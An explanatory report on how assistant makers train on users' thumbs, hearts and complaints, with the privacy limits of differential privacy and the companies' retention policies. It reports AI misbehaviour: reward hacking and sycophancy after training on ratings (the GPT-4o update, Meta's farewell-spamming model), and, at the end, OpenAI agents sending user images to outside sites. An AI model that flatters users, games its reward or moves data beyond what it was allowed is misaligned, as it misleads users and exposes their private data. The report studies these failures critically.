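# Learning from Users' Feedback on Deployed AI Models under Privacy Constraints

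## What does it mean to learn privately from users' feedback?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI let people react to answers with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or sometimes a heart. The companies behind them use these reactions to train later versions of the model and to check whether a new version pleases people more than the old one. They also watch for less deliberate reactions, such as a user asking for the same answer again. A feedback signal is any such trace of a user's reaction. The feedback record is what the company stores when a user reacts, and it is usually much bigger than the signal. A thumbs-up is one bit of information, but its record commonly includes the rated answer and the conversation before it, which might contain a medical question, a draft resignation letter or an employer's source code.

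Learning privately from users' feedback means using their feedback to improve a model while limiting what anyone can find out about them. Differential privacy is an exact definition of part of this goal, and Google was using it in its Chrome browser by 2014. Applying it to chat assistants is difficult, mostly because of the text collected with each rating.

### From a click to a changed model

Meta has published an unusually full account of the path from users' reactions to training data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) uses the "Love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot, a heart that users add by holding a finger on an answer. About 0.1% of the model's messages receive one. The team built a dataset of one million examples from live traffic, over-sampling answers with hearts so that they made up 10% of it. Each example contains up to ten turns of earlier conversation,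 the latest prompt, the model's answer, and a label of 1 if the answer got a heart or 0 if it did not. The dataset therefore also includes about 900,000 conversation excerpts in which the answer got no heart.

The text is there because the next stage needs it. From the examples the team trained a reward model, which predicts which answers people will like. Theirs takes in the conversation and the answer and puts out the probability of a heart. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, give the quantity that training tries to make small for each example:

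−[ s · log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u(x, y))) ]

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the answer, and u(x, y) is the reward model's raw score. The label s is 1 if the user gave the signal and 0 otherwise, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any score into a probability. The expression is near zero when the predicted probability is close to s. Without x, the model could learn only which answers please people regardless of the question.

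The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually starts from comparisons. Evaluators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states the standard formula for the probability that they prefer y₁ to y₂:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. People using a product mostly see one answer at a time, which is why Meta's team fitted a yes-or-no classifier to the hearts. From there on the two recipes are much the same.

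The next step is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update to the model makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as another reward signal in an update to GPT‑4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. Han and colleagues had their model write four candidate answers per prompt and trained it on the selected one. They weighted the heart score at 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. By this point, the original click remains only as a small change to the reward model's weights, which in turn affects the assistant that everybody uses.

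Companies also use feedback in simpler ways, such as choosing training examples. Nie and colleagues took prompts from user traffic, generated several answers to each, scored them, and kept the best answer as a training example if its score passed a threshold. They tried models of five user signals and used two of them for this, which predicted whether the user would continue the conversation and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. The conversations still go into training, but with better answers.

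Developers also use feedback to compare two versions of a model in an A/B test, where randomly chosen users get the new version and others keep the current one. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users and looks at total thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Meta's character team ran its tests for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic going to each version.

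This last use is quite different from the rest for privacy, because an A/B test on ratings needs only a few counts per version and no text. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* documentation, its coding tool Claude Code has a short survey about how the session is going that records only the rating, while the `/feedback` command sends a copy of the full conversation history, including code. The survey is enough for a company that only wants to know which version people prefer, but training a reward model in the usual way also requires the text that was rated.

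### Explicit and implicit signals

A thumbs-up or a written complaint is an explicit signal, because the user means it as a judgement. An implicit signal is behaviour from which the company infers a judgement. (Han and colleagues call the heart "implicit" as well, which stretches the word, since whoever presses it is giving an opinion on purpose.)

In chat, the most common implicit signal is probably the user's next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which implies that the first plot fell short. Because this signal is part of the conversation, a company can detect it only by running software over what the user wrote, whereas it could, in principle, separate a thumbs-down from the text around it. Other implicit signals are less tied to content. Nie and colleagues recorded whether the user continued the conversation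 within ten minutes. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these traces raised the accuracy of a reward model from 55% to 64%, but recording readers through a webcam is much more intrusive than offering them a button.

Coding tools produce implicit signals in bulk. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put its traffic at over 400 million requests a day. They illustrate how acceptance becomes a reward with a simple scheme: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing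 the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is p − 0.25. A model that maximizes this reward will therefore speak up only when it has at least a one-in-four chance of being right. (Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also takes account of the size of the suggestion.)

Developers have to decide what counts as a rejection. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which builds a similar system on an open-source coding plugin, a suggestion counts as rejected when the user makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass without pressing Tab, even if the user was only answering the phone. Cursor's larger coding agent, Composer, learns from slower signals. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe tracking whether the agent's edits persist in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.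 They turn users' responses into rewards and ship a new version as often as every five hours. To find out whether an edit persisted, the software has to check the user's code again after the agent has finished, so the feedback record can include information from after the exchange.

### Answering a question and reusing it

A hosted assistant runs on the company's servers, so the company must process the conversation in order to answer. Even Claude Code, which runs on the programmer's own machine, sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. Encryption in transit keeps eavesdroppers out, but the company still has the text. Adding enough noise to hide a prompt's meaning would also keep the assistant from answering the user's question. The privacy question for a hosted assistant is therefore whether the company afterwards keeps the conversation, shows it to people or trains on it.

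In 2026, GitHub distinguished between using data to run its coding assistant, Copilot, and using it for training. It announced that it would train on interaction data from individual users unless they opted out. The programme excludes the content of private repositories "at rest". GitHub says it chose those words deliberately, because Copilot does process private code while a developer is working with it. GitHub needs that code to run the service, and may also train on it if the developer has not opted out. Developers who opt out of training can keep using Copilot, but it will still process their code to provide the service.

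Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation tied to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. People may also see users' conversations. Nie and colleagues ran automatic checks meant to remove identifying details, then showed annotators the conversation history along with the answer under review.

Privacy is much easier to protect in browser telemetry, the usage and fault data that a browser sends to its maker, than in conversations with an AI assistant. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system that Google tried out in Chrome, among users who had agreed to report statistics. Google wanted to learn, among other things, how often unwanted software hijacked settings such as the user's search provider. Chrome works without Google knowing any person's settings, so the browser can add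 noise before it reports them, and Google need never receive the true values. The maker of an assistant could collect ratings in the same way, because it does not need a user's rating to answer the question, but it does need the actual conversation.

### What differential privacy promises

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, put the idea as a promise from whoever holds the data to the person the data describe: letting us use your data will not affect you, whatever other information is available now or later. No useful analysis can keep that promise perfectly, so the definition sets a limit on how far it may slip. Take a randomized procedure M, and two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

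Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Since D and D′ can be swapped, the bound holds in both directions. At ε = 0, the output has the same distribution with or without the person's data, so it carries no information about anyone. One person's data can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 148 times as likely at ε = 5. This ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise. Many systems use a looser version that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

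Publishing only totals can still reveal one person's data. Dwork and Roth give the example of two questions to a medical database: how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Both questions cover a large group, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals whether X has the trait. Adding enough random noise to each answer hides the difference.

Differential privacy also does not protect a person from the effects of findings that would have been made without their data. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance premium may go up, but differential privacy does not count this as a breach, because the premium would have gone up whether or not that smoker took part. In the same way, a company may learn from ratings that people asking about tax dislike long answers, and shorten its answers to everyone who asks about tax,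 without violating the definition.

### Randomized response

The simplest procedure that satisfies the definition was designed in the 1960s to get honest statistics from surveys on questions people had reason to lie about. To apply it to a thumbs rating, the user's device flips a fair coin before sending anything. On tails, it reports the true rating. On heads, it flips a second coin and reports "up" or "down" depending on the result. The device therefore reports the true rating with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 75% and the false one with probability 25%. A report is at most three times as likely under one true rating as under the other, so e^ε = 0.75/0.25 = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

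Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that a certain user had disliked an answer, and then saw a "down" report from that user. This would raise the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or the probability from 10% to 25%, but the user could still plausibly say that the report was the result of the coin flip.

The company can still estimate the overall share. If a fraction p of users truly gave a thumbs-up, the expected share of "up" reports is Y = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. Solving for p gives p = 2(Y − 0.25), so if 55% of reports are "up", the company estimates that 60% of users truly gave a thumbs-up. The estimate becomes more accurate with more users. The coin flips typically shift the estimate by nearly nine percentage points with 100 users, but by a little under one with 10,000.

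Randomizing reports distorts counts of rare signals the most. Suppose users give hearts to 0.1% of answers, which is Meta's rate, and their devices send a randomized report for every answer. With 100,000 answers, there are 100 real hearts, and the estimated count is typically off by about 270. With 100 million answers, there are 100,000 real hearts, and the typical error is under 9,000, which is accurate enough for a rough count.

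Repeated reporting weakens the protection. When the device flips fresh coins for each report, the privacy losses add up, so two reports with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of up to ε₁ + ε₂. Ten reports about the same fact at ln 3 each have a combined loss of about 11, and the factor of 3 grows to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Erlingsson and colleagues work out the case of a person who answers the same yes-or-no question 100 times under the two-coin scheme, with 75 of the reports being "yes". Each "yes" triples the odds that the truth is yes and each "no" cuts them to a third, so together the reports multiply the odds by 3⁵⁰. For an observer who began with even odds, the chance that the truth is "no" is then about 1.4 in 10²⁴.

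In their remedy, the device draws a noisy answer once, stores it, and bases all later reports on it. This suits a browser setting that stays the same for months. It protects ratings much less, because each rating is about a new model answer and a person's ratings tend to be related. Someone who rates twenty answers about the same illness reveals more with each rating, whatever the device has stored.

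### Who adds the noise, and what the guarantee covers

Randomized response on the user's device is an example of local differential privacy, in which the company never receives the true value. The original definition of differential privacy, from *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006), assumed a trusted server that holds the real data, computes the true answer to a question and adds noise before releasing it. This arrangement is called central differential privacy.

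The central version is far more accurate. One person can change a count of thumbs-up ratings by at most one, so the server needs only enough noise to hide a difference of one. For 10,000 users at ε = ln 3, that means a typical error of one or two ratings, compared with about 87 with the two coins. But users have to trust the company, because it still holds their true records. Central noise protects people from whoever sees the published count or uses the finished model, but not from the company's own staff or a thief who copies the database. Local noise protects against them too, but only for the value that the device randomized. A noisy thumbs-up attached to an exact copy of the conversation hides only the user's opinion, a limited guarantee that researchers call label privacy.

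A value of ε is also hard to interpret without knowing the unit of privacy, which is whose data, or how much of it, may differ between D and D′. OpenDP's *The Local Model* uses the example of a dataset of taxi trips. A guarantee for each trip hides whether a single trip took place but may reveal roughly how many trips a person made. A guarantee for each person hides whether they took a taxi at all. A guarantee for each user account falls between the two, because one person can open several accounts.

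With feedback, the unit protected might be one rating, one conversation or everything from one user, and the resulting guarantees can differ greatly. If someone rates 200 answers under a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per rating, adding up the guarantees gives a bound of ε = 20 for that person, which allows their ratings to make some outputs 485 million times as likely. Text can also be repeated across examples. In a dataset built like Meta's, where each example includes up to ten earlier turns, a phone number that a user typed once can appear in the examples for several later answers, so a guarantee that covers one example at a time would not fully cover it.

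## How much do users' ratings improve a model?

Privacy measures usually reduce what a company can learn from feedback, because they make the ratings less precise or prevent the company from seeing the conversations around them. How much that matters depends on how useful the feedback was. There is little public evidence on this, even though many products have a thumbs-up button. Ratings help a company build a model that people like more, but it is much less clear that they make a model more correct. In 2025 they probably helped to make ChatGPT worse.

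### Hearts and thumbs at Meta

The cleanest measurement comes from the Meta AI chatbot. Han and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the weight of the heart score, which was zero, 0.1 or 0.3. Each model answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Hearts are so rare that a 28% rise means only about 280 more per million messages. The 9.7% gain is also quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

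But helpfulness fell by 4% at the smaller weight and 16% at the larger, as scored by a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and contained about half as many follow-up questions. The share containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Training therefore rewarded farewells, and in some conversations the most heavily trained model wrote one in every reply while the user was still typing. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score through a shortcut the reward unintentionally allows.

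Hearts still helped predict which new users would keep using the product. Each additional ten percentage points of first-day answers given a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up, although people who like a product would probably rate its answers well and keep using it anyway. The reward model trained on hearts also forecast live results well. Across ten model versions, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts once users tried each version. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because few people give a heart to a refusal.

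Nie and colleagues, on Meta's character team, trusted such signals less. They trained a separate classifier, usually a small Llama model, to predict each of the five user reactions they tried: continuing the conversation, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up largely agreed with the team's main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' choices. The team used those two classifiers to pick training examples, but used none of the five in reinforcement learning.

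It had found several biases that reinforcement learning would have exploited. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the thumbs classifier favoured long answers over questions. They also give it at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and goodbyes, which rewards flattery. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can do well by recognizing the kind of conversation without judging the reply. It can also detect a user's good mood from earlier turns, regardless of the latest reply.

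After the public launch in July 2024, the team deployed eight more versions, and seven of them beat the existing model in week-long tests. The tests measured engagement breadth, which is the average share of the test period in which users were active, and engagement depth, which is how much the active users did. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These figures are for whole updates, which also included new annotations, new training methods and image generation. Image generation alone raised breadth by 1.7% when it was introduced. No test isolated the effect of the models of user signals. They probably contributed only a small share of the gain, since the annotators' preferences were the main reward. Engagement was also Meta's goal, and higher engagement does not show that users were better off.

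The twelfth version was the one that failed. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%, but a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The new version scored better on one reward model without holding people's interest any better. The team now tries to keep such win rates below 65%.

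### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT‑4o, which it released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

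The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a share w of the total weight, the frank answer scores 1 − 0.8w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below about 0.36. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary reward still scores the frank answer 0.4 higher.

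OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update, which it later described as the wrong call. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

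The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings produces a flattering model, and a test that counts the same kind of ratings records an improvement. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

The ratings may not have been the main cause, though. OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the changes may have contributed. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Measuring how much the ratings contributed would require testing the same update without the thumbs reward, and OpenAI's account does not report such a test.

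### Who rates and who does not

People who rate answers are a small and unusual sample of users, so ratings can rise because of a change in who rates, even if no more users are satisfied. Suppose that a model satisfies 90% of its users, and that 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones rate their answers. For 100,000 answers, the company receives 900 thumbs-up and 500 thumbs-down, so only 64% of ratings are positive. If a friendlier version satisfies no more users but gets 1.3% of the satisfied ones to rate, the company receives 1,170 thumbs-up, and the positive share rises to 70%.

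Hearts from Meta's users were concentrated in conversations where people bonded with the AI, asked for recommendations or wanted help with personal writing. When Han and colleagues trained a model on hearts, it improved most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Someone who gets a correct spreadsheet formula and closes the window leaves no heart, so a reward model trained on hearts gives that answer and a useless one similar scores.

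Users may also approve of answers that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used an automated classifier to find conversations that could distort a person's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions, as when a user asks the model to write each message in a romance. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these effects had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. Many of these users may have wanted to defer to the model, but the result is still a good reason to doubt that immediate approval shows an answer served someone well.

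Sharma and colleagues also warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary traffic, and that the kinds of conversations users rate may change over time. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about such mistakes, and emotional conversations may make up a larger share of the rated ones.

Some raters want the model to comply with inappropriate requests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examined two public collections of conversations: WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website where people compare models. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read these requests and found that users tend to praise a model for going along with inappropriate ones.

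At Meta, positive reactions were most common in emotional and personal conversations, which are probably the ones people would least want a company to keep.

### Ratings and complaints

A thumbs-down records that an answer failed but not why. Researchers distinguish the polarity of feedback (whether it is good or bad) from its content (what the user liked or disliked). If most of the value is in the content, a company that collects only ratings misses most of what it could learn.

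*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested this by training. From each collection, the researchers took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. They had GPT‑4o‑mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write a new answer. In one version it saw the complaint, and in the other it saw only the original request. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna‑7B and Mistral‑7B, on the new answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT‑4o‑mini's answers to randomly chosen requests, and also by a method called KTO that uses polarity alone, encouraging answers that users praised and discouraging ones they criticized. GPT‑4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. These are the scores for training on WildChat, where higher is better:

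| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped on the short questions in three of the four combinations of model and log and made almost no difference in the fourth, but it hurt on the long questions in all four. This may be because long requests already spell out what the user wants, and training a model to guess at unspoken wishes makes it follow instructions less closely. Polarity alone did worse in every column than copying a stronger model's answers to random requests. Most of the improvement came from having a better model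 answer real users' questions, and the users' reactions added little or did harm.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the grading is at fault. They had a model plant four kinds of error in good answers to 500 hard questions, producing 2,000 flawed answers. One error, for example, removes the condition from a database command, so that it deletes every user instead of only inactive ones. A larger and a smaller model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a simulated user's complaint explaining how to fix it. The complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 49.2% to 80.8% for the smaller. With 1,000 real complaints from chat logs, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%.

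They then asked a strong AI judge which revision was better in the cases where only the one written with the complaint had solved the problem. On the real complaints, the judge picked the correct revision in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. They attribute this to AI judges tending to overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. If so, benchmarks that use AI judges understate how much people's complaints improve answers.

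The result with planted errors is fairly convincing because the right correction is known. The result with real complaints is weaker because the automated check of whether a revision had solved the problem agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised answers one at a time and did not train a model, so their results don't show whether a model would avoid the same error with the next user. Biased grading may explain part of the poor results on WildBench, but using complaints did raise the same GPT‑4 judge's scores on MT-Bench.

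Many complaints also apply only to the person who made them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan. An AI filter classified only 48% of the real complaints as containing something that should change the answer for everybody.

Complaints seem to need careful sorting before a model is trained on them. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) turned each complaint into short rules, such as using a non-technical news style, and had the model rewrite its answer to follow them. Models trained directly on the rewritten answers did worse than the same models without that training in ten of sixteen comparisons, which covered two models, four kinds of task and two training methods.

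Their own system, UNO, groups similar requests and complaints, then has the model guess the rules for each request without seeing the complaint. Where the guesses come close to what users asked for, UNO trains the model directly if a check shows an improvement. For the other groups, it trains a critic that comments on the model's draft before the model writes a final answer. UNO raised the average score in all eight combinations of model and task, by 0.8 to 6.1 points on a normalized scale, though mostly with simulated users. It is most cautious about complaints that the model could not have predicted, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider the most valuable. Such a complaint may be an important correction or nonsense, and the model often can't reliably tell which without already knowing what the complaint would teach it.

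### Thanks for a failed attempt

Mistakes in reading feedback can build up when a model trains on it repeatedly. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models work by day and train each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. He did 127 runs, lasting up to a year, with simulated users. In most of them, the model shopped on a simulated website. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it averaged 55 after a week and 27 after two weeks.

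Kongsilp then had a separate small model read the users' reactions. One version counted polite remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" as praise. Three of its five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. A stricter version, which first checked whether the user had given a verdict, kept four of five runs between 53 and 60 for two weeks. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts they trained on had actually succeeded. Kongsilp does not know why, but the stricter version accepted only about two attempts a day.

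He also tested the models in customer service, where the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had really changed a booking. They sincerely thanked it even when it had failed, and 80% of the conversations accepted for training were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in thirty days. Training only on true successes also lowered it, to 13%, so bad feedback was not the only cause. These were very small models, and on the shopping site they mostly learned to complete a purchase. But real users often cannot check the result either. When someone asks an assistant about a drug interaction or a tax rule, their thumbs-up usually shows only that the answer sounded right.

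### Which gains need the text?

Han and colleagues could have measured the 28% rise in hearts without using any text. But if every device had randomized its report with two coin flips, the noise would have hidden a difference of 280 hearts per million messages.

Training needs the text as well as the rating. In Kongsilp's runs, the verdict only determined which attempts the model trained on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried reducing the complaint to a statement that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys. This raised the share of errors fixed by 3.4 percentage points for the larger model and 10.3 for the smaller, about a third of the gain from the full complaint. The model still had the question and the faulty answer to work from.

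Some gains come from what users write, without any ratings. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from users of the latest version and the other on prompts from users of earlier versions. The newer prompts raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Hiding users' ratings would not have protected the people who wrote those prompts. Before choosing how to protect feedback, a company therefore has to determine which of the gains it wants require only ratings and which require users' text.

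## What happens to a conversation once the user rates an answer?

Clicking a thumbs-up can change how long a company keeps a conversation and what the company does with it. At OpenAI and Google, rating an answer can make the conversation available for training even if the user has turned training off. Human reviewers may then read the text, thieves or courts may obtain it from storage, and a model available to the public may retain traces of it.

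### The companies' rules in late 2026

The rules for consumers are spread across help pages and policies: OpenAI's page on training data, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), and Microsoft's answers to privacy questions about its consumer assistant, Copilot. This assistant is a different product from GitHub Copilot, the coding tool.

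| Assistant | Does the company train on ordinary chats? | What does a rating add? | How long does the company keep chats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | No fixed period given for rated chats |
| Claude (Anthropic) | If the user allows it | Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it | Up to 5 years for rated chats |
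| Gemini (Google) | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | With the setting off, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off, up to 3 years after review |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Microsoft reviews the feedback | 18 months by default |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Yes | Feedback joins the other data on the user's dealings with the AI | Meta decides case by case |

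OpenAI has described its practice in two ways. According to its help page, a thumbs-down from a user who has opted out of training may still be used for training, along with the conversation. In an overview of its privacy measures, however, OpenAI (2025) listed the people whose feedback goes into RLHF: AI trainers, employees, testers who attack the model to find its faults, and users whose settings allow model improvement. That list suggests that feedback from opted-out users is excluded.

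Anthropic's rule for ratings is also separate from its training setting. Before using the feedback, Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID, such as an email address, and it does not combine the feedback with their other conversations. The stored record excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but includes anything the user copied from them into the chat.

Google's rule extends furthest beyond the rated answer. Someone who has turned off Keep activity and complains about a bad recipe may also send Google the medical question they asked that morning, with any files they uploaded. Google would otherwise keep those chats for 72 hours, but after feedback it may keep them for up to three years. Sending feedback can also override a separate setting, off by default, that controls whether Google uses voice recordings and shared video to improve its services.

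Meta makes less of a distinction between feedback and the rest of a conversation. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, interprets the policy that took effect in December 2025 as covering prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback. Meta says its training datasets may include names and other details that people give its AI, and that the labels on its data can include human ratings.

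Microsoft does not train on chats from users who are under 18, users who are not signed in, or users in a few countries, including Brazil, South Korea and Nigeria. Before training, it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and account identifiers, and blurs faces in uploaded images.

Whether a click under these rules counts as legal consent depends on the country. In practice, a person who wants to report a bad answer is thinking about that answer and may well have forgotten what else is in the conversation.

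### Business customers

OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, and Microsoft does not train Copilot on the chats of people signed in with an organization's account. But under the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down again lets the company store the whole conversation for up to five years and train on it. One employee's rating can therefore allow training on text that the employer had assumed would be excluded. Owners of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can prevent this by switching off the rating buttons for their whole organization.

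Google treats business feedback more cautiously. For customers of Workspace, its office software, Google uses ratings to track overall satisfaction, fix bugs and improve safety features, but not to train the generative models behind the service. It may keep the feedback for up to 18 months. In apps such as Gmail and Docs, the feedback form has checkboxes for sharing the prompt and the output. These are ticked by default, so Google receives the text unless the user unticks them.

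A person who chats with a business may not get the protections that business customers of AI companies get. Businesses can use Meta's AI to answer their customers, and Meta says it may use those customers' messages and feedback to improve its AI. The customer, the business and Meta can all see the conversation.

### Human reviewers

Automatic scores miss many faults, so companies pay people to read conversations. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate, harmful or low-quality, and write better ones to train the model. Specially trained teams also review feedback. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside contractors, but warns users not to enter anything confidential they would not want a reviewer to see.

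Turning off training does not always prevent human review. When the Keep activity setting is off, Google's staff may still read chats to protect the service and the public. Microsoft offers no way to opt out of human review, because it uses that review to investigate suspected violations of its rules. It also has outside research organizations examine Copilot logs for safety risks.

*AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that several contract workers repeatedly came across personal data while reading real conversations with Meta's chatbot. The data included phone numbers, email addresses and hobbies, and two workers said they had seen selfies that users had sent. These are the workers' own accounts and don't show how often chats contained personal data. As Nie and colleagues described, Meta's character team ran automatic checks to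 remove identifying details before annotators saw a chat. The contractors' accounts suggest that such checks, where Meta used them, missed some personal data.

If a company picks rated conversations for review, its reviewers will probably see more personal conversations than they would in a random sample of traffic. Positive reactions cluster in emotional conversations, at least at Meta, and complaints often follow a bad answer about someone's health or work.

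### Breaches, insiders and the 53 images

Stored conversations are also a target. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat history that could be read without attacking a model.

An employee with access they shouldn't have could copy conversations in the same way. Separating the conversations from user accounts makes it harder to look up a particular person by email address, but gives much less protection against someone who searches the text for a surname, an employer or a diagnosis.

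On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had sent data from its training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, reports that the company had found 53 instances in which images that users had put into ChatGPT ended up on image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so the sites did not advertise them publicly, but anyone who has an unlisted link can usually open it. OpenAI had worked with the hosting providers to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest.

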